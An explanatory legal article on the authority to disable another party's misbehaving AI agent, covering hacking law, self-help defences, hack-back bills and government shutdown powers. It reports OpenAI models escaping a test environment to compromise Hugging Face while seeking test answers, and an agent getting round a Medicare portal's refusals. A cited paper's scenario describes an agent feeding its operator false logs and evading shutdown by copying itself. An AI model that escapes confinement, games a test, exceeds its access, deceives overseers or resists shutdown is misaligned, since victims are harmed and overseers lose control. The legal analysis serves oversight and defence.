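# Legal authority to disable another party's misbehaving autonomous AI agent

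## What does it mean to disable someone else's AI agent, and when has the question arisen?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other computer systems, with little or no human approval of each step. A person gives it a goal, such as finding out how much a country spends on a certain medicine, and the agent searches websites, runs programs and sends requests until it reaches the goal or stops. Most of this work is harmless, but sometimes an agent harms people who never agreed to deal with it, while the party that deployed it is absent or is unwilling or unable to stop it. The law on disabling another party's agent concerns who may then step in, by what means and on what conditions. Most of that law predates AI agents and comes from computer crime law, contract law, police powers and international law.

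To disable an agent is to stop it from acting, whether by blocking it, cutting off its access, shutting down its model or deleting it from a machine. These methods have different effects because the model may run in one data centre while the agent acts through accounts, passwords and small programs on many other machines. Shutting down the model can leave those programs in place, and if only the programs are removed, the model can start again elsewhere.

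An agent's developer is the firm that made the model, its operator is the party that set it to work, and its host is the party whose machines it runs on. One firm may fill all three roles, or they may be separate parties in different countries that barely know of each other. The other parties are the victim, who has the strongest reason to stop the agent but usually the least control over it, and the governments of all the places involved.

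### Four ways to interfere with an agent

The legal question is whose property, contract or business someone disturbs to stop an agent, because courts do not treat the agent itself as a person with rights. On that basis, there are four kinds of interference.

The most familiar response is to block the agent on machines the defender owns or runs. A bank or hospital closes the connection the agent came through, deletes whatever it left behind and changes the passwords it stole. Companies have done the same to viruses and human intruders for decades without asking a court first.

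Whoever granted access can withdraw it. A host can end the rental of a server, an online service can close an account, and a developer that serves its model over the internet can stop answering the operator's requests. Contracts usually specify when they may do this, and standard terms tend to give them broad discretion to act against abuse. A host that cuts off the wrong customer may face a claim for breach of contract, but seldom anything worse. This method has a large gap because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download those weights and run the model on their own machines, which leaves the developer with no access to withdraw.

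Ordering the operator to stop its agent means acting against a person or company rather than interfering with the machines. A court can issue such an order, as can a regulator if a statute gives it the power, but a victim can only ask the operator to stop. The order needs an ordinary legal basis, like those governments use against factories and drug makers, and the operator can contest it. This approach fails when there is no one to carry out the order.

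A rescuer can also enter someone else's machine, by logging in or breaking in, and kill or delete the agent's programs. Entering a machine to stop harm that comes from it is usually called hacking back. Most countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and a good motive alone does not excuse it. The machine's owner may be innocent, and the rescuer may pick the wrong machine or destroy other people's work along with the agent. Entry therefore nearly always needs a special justification, such as the owner's consent, a warrant, a statute or, when the machine is in another country, a rule of international law that permits or excuses the act.

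In practice, withdrawing access and breaking in can overlap a little. A rented server belongs to the host, but the files on it generally belong to the customer, so a host that deletes an agent from its own server is also deleting someone else's data. Rental terms normally cover this, which makes it closer to withdrawing access than to breaking in.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced for the purpose. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Hugging Face runs the leading public repository of AI models and datasets, and it had no part in the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The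 OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and by the next day they had administrator-level control in several groups of machines. Hugging Face stopped the attack, which ended on 13 July according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed the agents from the affected machines, rebuilt those machines and revoked the stolen passwords and access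 tokens. It also reported the matter to law enforcement, and a bill in the US Congress followed.

Everything Hugging Face describes took place on its own systems or involved access it had issued. Its account includes blocking and withdrawing access but no action on anyone else's machines, which makes its part of the response legally straightforward.

At the time, Hugging Face knew a good deal about what the agents had done but not whose they were. It had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI models to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On 16 July it could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards broken or on one that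 someone had downloaded and was running freely. This affected how the agents could be stopped, because the developer of a commercial model could have cut them off soon after a phone call, while no developer could have cut off a downloaded model.

OpenAI did not know either, although the agents were its own and were running on its test systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the 16 July notice to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to strange activity on its own network, and it began stopping the test runs. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, which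 is how OpenAI learned that its models were the attackers. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July and later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage.

Two parties stopped the agents, six days apart. Hugging Face had removed them from its own systems by 13 July, which protected it but left the agents running. Between then and 19 July, by OpenAI's account, they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster there. Only OpenAI, which controlled the model, could end their activity altogether, and it acted late because it noticed late. If the agents had targeted another outside organisation next, Hugging Face's defences would not have protected it.

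The intrusion was deep but did modest harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Nobody had to decide at the time whether to break into someone else's machine to prevent worse harm.

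### Tracing and attribution

The agents attacked Hugging Face from a program they had taken over, which a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, rather than directly from OpenAI. Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised, Forlini reports, and the customer had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI later added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident and had used one of the accounts as a relay. If someone at Hugging Face had struck back on 12 July by disabling the immediate source of the attack, they would have disabled a bystander's system, and the agents could have moved to another base.

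Tracing means finding out by technical means which machine, model or person an action came from. It tends to happen in stages, and investigators may identify the machine within hours but take much longer to identify the model and the operator. In July, the information identifying the model and the operator came from inside OpenAI, and it is unclear how long Hugging Face would have needed to find it alone. Covino and colleagues take the incident as evidence that attacks by agents are hard to detect and trace. They propose that agents which deal with critical infrastructure should carry lasting identifiers that others can verify, and that the large model and cloud companies should set up a joint body to detect and disrupt hostile agents.

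Security specialists often call this work "attribution", and Covino and colleagues use the verb "attribute" in that sense. In international law, however, attribution is the rule under which an act counts as the act of a state. Perfect tracing in July would have led to OpenAI, a private company in the United States. It would not have shown that the United States had attacked Hugging Face, because a private company's conduct does not ordinarily count as the conduct of its government.

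A cyber-espionage campaign that came to light earlier, in November 2025, is a contrasting case. Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, carried out most of the operations on its own. Covino and colleagues describe the campaign as sponsored by the Chinese state, with people directing and overseeing the model. Tracing the activity to Claude, or to Anthropic's servers, would have done little to establish who was legally responsible. Attribution depends on the link between the people giving directions and a government. Technical evidence can help prove that link, but a lawyer still has to apply the legal rule to that evidence.

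### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The Hugging Face attack became public first, but another OpenAI agent had broken into a third party's system three weeks earlier without anyone knowing. On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI was running internally had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The agent obtained both public and non-public files.

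No published account names anyone who stopped this agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Its timeline lists nothing between the breach and 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The team found it while reviewing billions of past runs, a review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face affair. Most likely the agent finished its task or its run ended. The only interference it met was the portal's automatic refusal, which did not work.

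OpenAI told no one in Australia for another four weeks. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of it nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems about three months after the agent had gone.

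OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the government began to examine whether the company had committed a crime. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also reviewed the government's own readiness. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the breach as an early real-world example of the risks of advanced AI.

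Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed under questioning by a parliamentary committee in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. The extent of Australia's legal powers hardly mattered in June, because it could not have used them against an agent it did not know about.

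### The hospital case

Nobody in either incident had to choose between allowing serious harm and interfering with someone else's property. The hospital case below is an invented example in which someone must make that choice.

A company in Country A runs an AI agent on 40 rented servers in Country B. Another 3,000 customers, who have no connection with the agent, use the same servers. The agent is locking the patient records of 12 hospitals in Country C. The hospitals will have to stop surgery within six hours, and the company is not responding.

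| Kind of interference | Who could try it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the agent on one's own system | The 12 hospitals | They must find and remove it on 12 separate sets of systems, and blocking it does not unlock records it has already locked |
| Withdrawing access | The host in Country B; the developer, if it serves the model over the internet | The host may have to switch off servers that 3,000 other customers depend on |
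| Ordering the operator to stop | A court or regulator in Country A | The company is not answering, and an order takes time |
| Entering the servers | The hospitals, a security firm they hire, or officials of Country C | The machines belong to the host, stand in another country and hold other people's data |

Six hours is very little time to stop an agent. At Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team and AI tools for analysing attacks, about two days passed between the agents' first commands on its servers and the end of the attack. Services Australia needed more than a day to open an email and several more to confirm what it said. A hospital would probably do no better than either. If the hospitals cannot block the agent in time, the quickest lawful remedy may be to call the host, who can cut the agent off without breaking into anything. If the host does not answer, refuses,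 or cannot separate the agent from the 3,000 customers, Country C would have to consider entering machines that it has no ordinary right to enter.

The mix of countries also means that more than one body of law applies. Domestic law is the law of a single country, and it governs what firms, private people and officials may do. It determines whether a hospital's security firm commits a crime by entering a server, whether the host may cancel the rental, and whether police need a warrant. International law governs how states must behave towards each other. It calls Country C, which suffers the harm, the injured state, and Country B, where the agent runs, the territorial state. Officials have to satisfy both bodies of law because they act for a state. If a judge in Country C authorised the police to enter the 40 servers, the police would be acting lawfully under Country C's law, but Country B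 could still object that foreign officials had acted on its territory without its consent, which no judge in Country C can give. A private security firm risks prosecution in Country B, and perhaps at home as well, but international law hardly applies to it unless a state is behind its actions.

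## What may a firm do against another party's agent without a court or government?

A firm may block another party's agent on the firm's own machines because computer crime law punishes unauthorised interference, and the firm decides what is authorised there. It may also isolate the agent instead of removing it, for example by steering it into a closed-off copy of the network where it can keep running without affecting real systems. Recording what the agent sends is usually lawful too. US wiretap law restricts interception but lets a party to a communication record it, and a server's owner is normally a party to whatever an intruder sends there.

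The recordings matter because the victim will probably need someone else's help. A host or developer can suspend the agent's account under a contract, but the victim is not a party to that contract, so it can report a breach but cannot ordinarily enforce the terms. A log of which address sent which commands, and when, makes it much easier for a host to decide whether to believe a stranger's complaint.

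### Amazon v. Perplexity

Blocking works only if the firm can recognise the agent. Amazon faced this problem in 2025, after the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that shops for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text that identifies them, but Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the agent. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the identifying text.

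Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

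The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that an agent is a tool, not a person, and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The browser ran on the user's computer. The Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions for navigating the site, but Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and pointed out that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices.

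The decision is narrow. The judges did not decide whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass). They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity's agent may therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit returns to the district court.

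A site owner can thus refuse an agent and try to block it, but the refusal does not necessarily make the company behind the agent liable for hacking. An older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is more helpful to site owners. Power Ventures kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop, and the court held it liable under the Act. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

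An agent that breaks in with stolen passwords is also very different from a shopping assistant whose user owns the account. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI was running them itself, so a court could not have attributed the access to a separate user.

### Why hacking back is generally a crime

If blocking fails and the victim knows which server the agent runs on, entering that server would normally be an offence under the same Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The offences that fit best are (1) intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and (2) knowingly sending a program, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The Act covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, including those outside the United States whose use affects US commerce.

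Access means entering a system or part of one, such as a folder or database. Logging in counts, even with a working password that the agent left in the victim's logs. Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, usually the host or the customer who rents the machine. A rescuer who means to enter a machine without permission has the required intent, however good the cause. The Act counts it as damage if someone corrupts data, software or a computer system, or makes any of them harder to use. Deleting an agent fits that definition closely because it is meant to make a program unavailable.

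Unauthorised access to information carries up to one year in prison for a first offence, or five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year, affects ten or more computers or impairs someone's medical care. Anyone who conspires to commit these offences also faces punishment, which could include a client who asks a security firm to break in. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no exemption for victims.

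The damage offence does not require entry, so it may also limit what a defender can leave on its own machines for an agent to find. Agents read the text they come across, and it can change what they do. A notice that reads "this is a hospital, stop" is surely harmless. Text designed to make the agent wipe its operator's server looks more like sending a damaging command, even though the defender never left its own network. Courts have not yet settled where the line between the two falls.

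Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 reaches much the same result. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Unlike the US access offence, it does not require the intruder to obtain any information. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised and that impair a computer or risk doing so, if the person intends the impairment or is reckless about it. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by a London law firm, warns that firms which take security measures far beyond their own systems may break laws aimed at criminals. Such firms would have to hope that prosecutors chose not to charge them.

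### The operator may lack the intent that the rescuer has

The same rules can treat the party that caused the harm more leniently than the party that tried to stop it. The table compares the two parties in the hospital case, assuming a US-style statute applies and the operator never asked for an attack.

| Element | The company whose agent locked the records | A security firm that enters the 40 servers |
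|---|---|---|
| Access | Disputed, because the agent entered the hospitals' systems and a court must decide whose act that was | Clear, because the firm's own staff logged in |
| Authorisation | None from the hospitals | None from the host or the company |
| Intent | Doubtful if nobody wanted or expected a break-in | Clear |
| Damage | Locked patient records | Deleted programs, and perhaps other customers' data |

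How hard it is to prove the operator's intent depends on what the operator asked for and what it knew. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), there is little difficulty where a user tells an agent to hack, since the agent is then the user's instrument. Where a user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent did its work. Such deliberate avoidance, known as wilful blindness, can substitute for knowledge. If neither developer nor operator could have anticipated the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

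Many lawyers think a prosecution over the Hugging Face attack would be difficult. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case against the company would be unlikely to succeed because it would require at least recklessness. The AFP article, published by eNCA as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, also quotes experts who think a civil claim has better prospects. Hugging Face's chief executive said it would not take legal action for now.

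In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are more willing to see a crime. They point to the offence of intentionally accessing a computer and recklessly causing damage, and argue that testing a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside world could be reckless. But that offence still requires the access to be intentional, since recklessness applies only to the damage.

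They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The case helps prosecutors less than it appears to, because Morris wrote the program to enter other people's machines and so clearly intended to access them, even if he did not want the damage. An operator that believed its agent was safely confined has a much better defence. Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar gap in Britain and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

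The operator may still have to pay. Negligence doesn't require intent, and Alston & Bird note that defendants in California generally can no longer avoid civil liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. The operator also faces more criminal risk once someone tells it what the agent is doing, because ignored warnings are evidence of what it knew. A victim should therefore write to the operator immediately, even if no answer is likely.

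### Private self-help defences

A rescuer would probably argue that the emergency justified the entry. The common law has long allowed some self-help, partly because courts can take years and, as the legal textbook site Open Casebook notes, may be unavailable during an emergency. The most promising arguments are defence of property, private necessity and abatement of nuisance, though none was designed for computers.

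Defence of property allows reasonable force against an intrusion, usually after asking the intruder to stop if there is time. *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015), the closest scholarly treatment for machines, considers whether a landowner may shoot down a trespassing drone or hold a trespassing driverless car as security for damage. Froomkin and Colangelo argue for fairly broad self-help rights, especially to protect privacy, because the person on the ground often cannot tell what a robot can do. In an earlier draft quoted by DroneLife (2014), they reason that the landowner may often assume the worst unless there is persuasive notice that the robot is harmless. The defender must still weigh the robot's value against the likely harm, and Froomkin joked in an interview, GE's *Robot Law*, that you have less right to damage a drone the fancier it looks.

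Other lawyers are more cautious. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, Calo says that tort law generally discourages self-help, and that destroying someone's drone would probably be justified only by a threat to a person or perhaps to property. When a Californian man had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, a small claims court found that he had acted unreasonably whether or not the drone was over his land. Froomkin thought the location did matter, but that a person who shoots a drone outside their own land should pay for it.

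That concession makes it hard to extend the argument to hacking back. A drone over the defender's garden corresponds to an agent on the defender's own server, which the defender may already remove. An agent on a rented server abroad is more like a drone parked in a stranger's garage. To apply defence of property there, a court would have to accept that the right to repel an intruder includes pursuing it onto someone else's property, and that a firm can reasonably judge the danger from logs even though the machine it has traced may belong to another victim, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

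Private necessity is a better fit when the property's owner is innocent. It allows a person to use or damage someone else's property to avoid a much greater harm, generally on condition that they pay for the damage. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case of 1908, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the dock owner became liable after his employee untied it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, two years later, a Minnesota court held that a ship's owner had to pay for damage to a dock where the ship had sheltered. By analogy, a security firm might enter a host's server to save patients and then compensate the host. A court would have to treat the server like the dock and accept that money could compensate the 3,000 other customers, which is hard to do for deleted files if nobody knows what was in them.

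Abatement of nuisance lets a person stop a continuing interference with their land, in some cases by entering the neighbour's property. The person must normally give notice first, unless the danger is too urgent, and must do no more damage than necessary. An agent that repeatedly attacks from one server resembles a neighbour's leaking pipe in some ways. But nuisance protects the use of land, so a court would have to extend it to data and computer systems, and decide who counts as a neighbour when the victim and the server are on different continents.

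Even if a court accepted one of these extensions, the firm would still face the criminal statute. A defence to a claim for damages does not automatically excuse a crime, and Froomkin and Colangelo wrote on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that their paper concentrates more on civil remedies than on criminal law. In a 2001 case about medical cannabis, the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may ever recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not written into a statute. Courts that allow the defence normally require the accused to show that no reasonable lawful alternative existed, which a firm that never telephoned the host probably could not do.

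### Should hacking back be legal?

The debate over digital self-defence began long before AI agents. Supporters cite a shortage of police. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) relays security writer Tom Uren's argument that private firms could fill the gap, because the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority criminal groups and US military and intelligence hackers have other priorities. In *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh rejects the complaint that digital self-defence is vigilantism, since the law has long let people defend their property. AI agents add another reason to allow it, because an agent can do its damage over a weekend, perhaps before any official has read the complaint.

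Opponents worry that defenders will hit the wrong target, and *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about this and about escalation. Mishcon de Reya adds that criminals could pose as defenders. The speed of agents is also a reason for caution, because a firm trying to keep up with one would probably use an agent of its own, which might overstep too. The case for legalisation is strongest for limited steps that the firm can undo, such as pausing a program, and much weaker for deleting anything from an unfamiliar machine.

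Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, but it did not pass. The bill would have given victims of a cyberattack a defence to prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker or to disrupt a continuing attack, provided they notified the FBI first. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's information on someone else's computer, and the bill would have tightly restricted action against intermediaries. Victims who used the defence could still have faced civil suits.

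Newer proposals depend on government permission. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill for cyber letters of marque, named after the licences that once let private ships attack a country's enemies, and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a companion bill in the House. Hardy reports that Lee wants participants to split the profits with the government, and that the bill had made no progress four weeks later. Profit-sharing would be a poor incentive to act against a runaway agent, since the agent may have stolen nothing of value. *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also approved a pilot scheme for private-sector hacking in July.

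The president then acted without Congress. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum dated 12 August, allows vetted US companies to enter and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf. Two senior officials, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme and must review every operation and approve it in writing. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

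It is unclear how much legal protection the companies get. The programme relies on the Act's exemption for law enforcement, and Hardy notes that nobody has tested in court whether this covers a private contractor. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) warns that participants could face civil suits at home and prosecution abroad, because a US government contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-October the government was still moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how it would pay or protect the firms.

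The programme would seldom help against an agent that misbehaves by accident, because it targets foreign groups that conduct cyber-enabled crime, and the company behind such an agent may have committed no crime. It also gives firms no right to act on their own judgement, so a company that stops an agent without written approval is in the same legal position as before August.

### An emergency order from a civil court

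A firm that is not allowed to enter a server can ask a civil court to order someone else to shut the server down. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims seek an injunction as well as damages. In urgent cases, a US court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that it would otherwise suffer immediate harm that money could not repair. The applicant does not need to know the defendant's name, since US courts allow suits against a "John Doe".

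Microsoft has used this method for years against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its action against Trickbot, a botnet that had infected more than a million devices and helped to spread ransomware, shows how quickly it can work:

- **6 October 2020:** Microsoft and a financial industry group filed their case in a federal court in Virginia. The court granted an order the same day that let them have the botnet's control servers disabled and stop its operators from renting more.
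- **12 October:** Microsoft made the action public.
- **18 October:** By Microsoft's count, it and its partners had disabled 120 of 128 servers. These included 62 of the 69 they had first identified and 58 of the 59 that the criminals had tried to add as replacements.

The court ruled in less than a day, but only because Microsoft brought a thorough investigation and a list of servers. A US order does not directly bind a foreign host, so the work abroad depended on other companies and authorities. Trickbot's operators later rebuilt much of their network. An agent that can rent its own servers might rebuild faster, so an order should cover replacement machines as well as known ones.

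The Perplexity case suggests what an applicant for an injunction against an AI agent should prepare. Amazon had to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order. Smith found its evidence of harm weak because Amazon relied largely on a poorer shopping experience and on security risks that Perplexity said it had dealt with. Hospitals about to cancel surgery would have no trouble showing irreparable harm. They would find it harder to prove that the operator intentionally accessed their systems, so they should also bring claims in negligence and trespass.

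### What the hospitals' security firm may do

Suppose the 12 hospitals hire a security firm in the first of their six hours, and Countries B and C both have laws like the US Act. The firm may do whatever the hospitals authorise on their own systems, including restoring records from backups. It should copy the logs before deleting anything, because everyone it contacts next will want evidence.

By the end of the second hour, the firm should have sent that evidence to the host in Country B, to the company in Country A and, if the model runs over the internet, to the developer. The host can suspend the account. It can also authorise the firm to enter its systems, though perhaps not to access files belonging to the 3,000 other customers. Meanwhile, a lawyer in Country B can ask a court there for an emergency order, since an order from Country C would not bind the host. The hospitals would probably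 need to have arranged for that lawyer before the attack.

Suppose nobody has replied by the fifth hour, and the firm searches the hospitals' logs and finds a working password for the servers. If it logs in and deletes the agent from all 40 servers, it far exceeds the ten-computer threshold for the more serious damage offence. The hospitals could be liable as conspirators if they agreed to the plan. The host and any customer who lost data could sue if their losses were large enough.

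The key that unlocks the patient records may be stored on one of the servers. Copying only that key would damage nothing, but the firm would still be obtaining information without authorisation, and a prosecutor could argue that it acted for commercial gain because the hospitals are paying it. A necessity defence is probably strongest here, since patients are in danger, the intrusion is small and the host has not answered. A prosecutor might well decide not to bring charges, but the firm cannot know that in the fifth hour, and its staff would risk prison. A cautious firm would give the password to the host and to the police in both countries, and let the authorities decide whether anyone may use it.

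## When can a government order a company to stop its agent?

Governments recall medicines, ground aircraft and close factories under statutes written for each product or industry. No US federal statute yet gives officials a general power to order the shutdown of an AI agent, so in 2026 the US government relied on courts and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union has a dedicated law, but it works too slowly for most emergencies.

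A government order has a big advantage over anything a victim can do alone, because the company that receives it can stop the agent with its own passwords and nobody has to break into anything. However, the order only works if someone is there to obey it.

### What US officials can do now

If an operator ignores a request to stop its agent, US officials can ask a court for an injunction, but they must show that someone is breaking the law. The attorney general can seek an immediate order against continuing fraud, for example, but an agent that locks hospital records by accident may not be committing fraud. Aviation and banking regulators can act faster, but only within their own industries, so their powers are of little help against a general-purpose agent on rented servers.

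*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It lists the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with the least targeted and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
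| 2. Disconnect the agent or revoke its passwords voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has passwords and accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
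| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to keep the agent online, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The paper's main example resembles the hospital case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot help because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent.

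Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut power to the machines running an agent. Officials would first have to find the machines, which is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are more possible sites and they are smaller. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power generated or stored on site. If the companies will not act voluntarily, the government's realistic option is to go to court.

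The obvious emergency statutes give the government little authority to stop an agent. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, but Congress wrote it to keep power flowing, so using it to cut off one customer would require a strained reading. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

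In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore these obstacles. The legal gap therefore matters most when a moderately dangerous agent is running on identifiable machines. Colgan and colleagues also concede that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face attack and wants shutdown procedures for severe problems to run without human help. Such procedures would make a government order more useful, since a company can only obey an order that it has the technical means to carry out.

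### The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to get Anthropic to switch off two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

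At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

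The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

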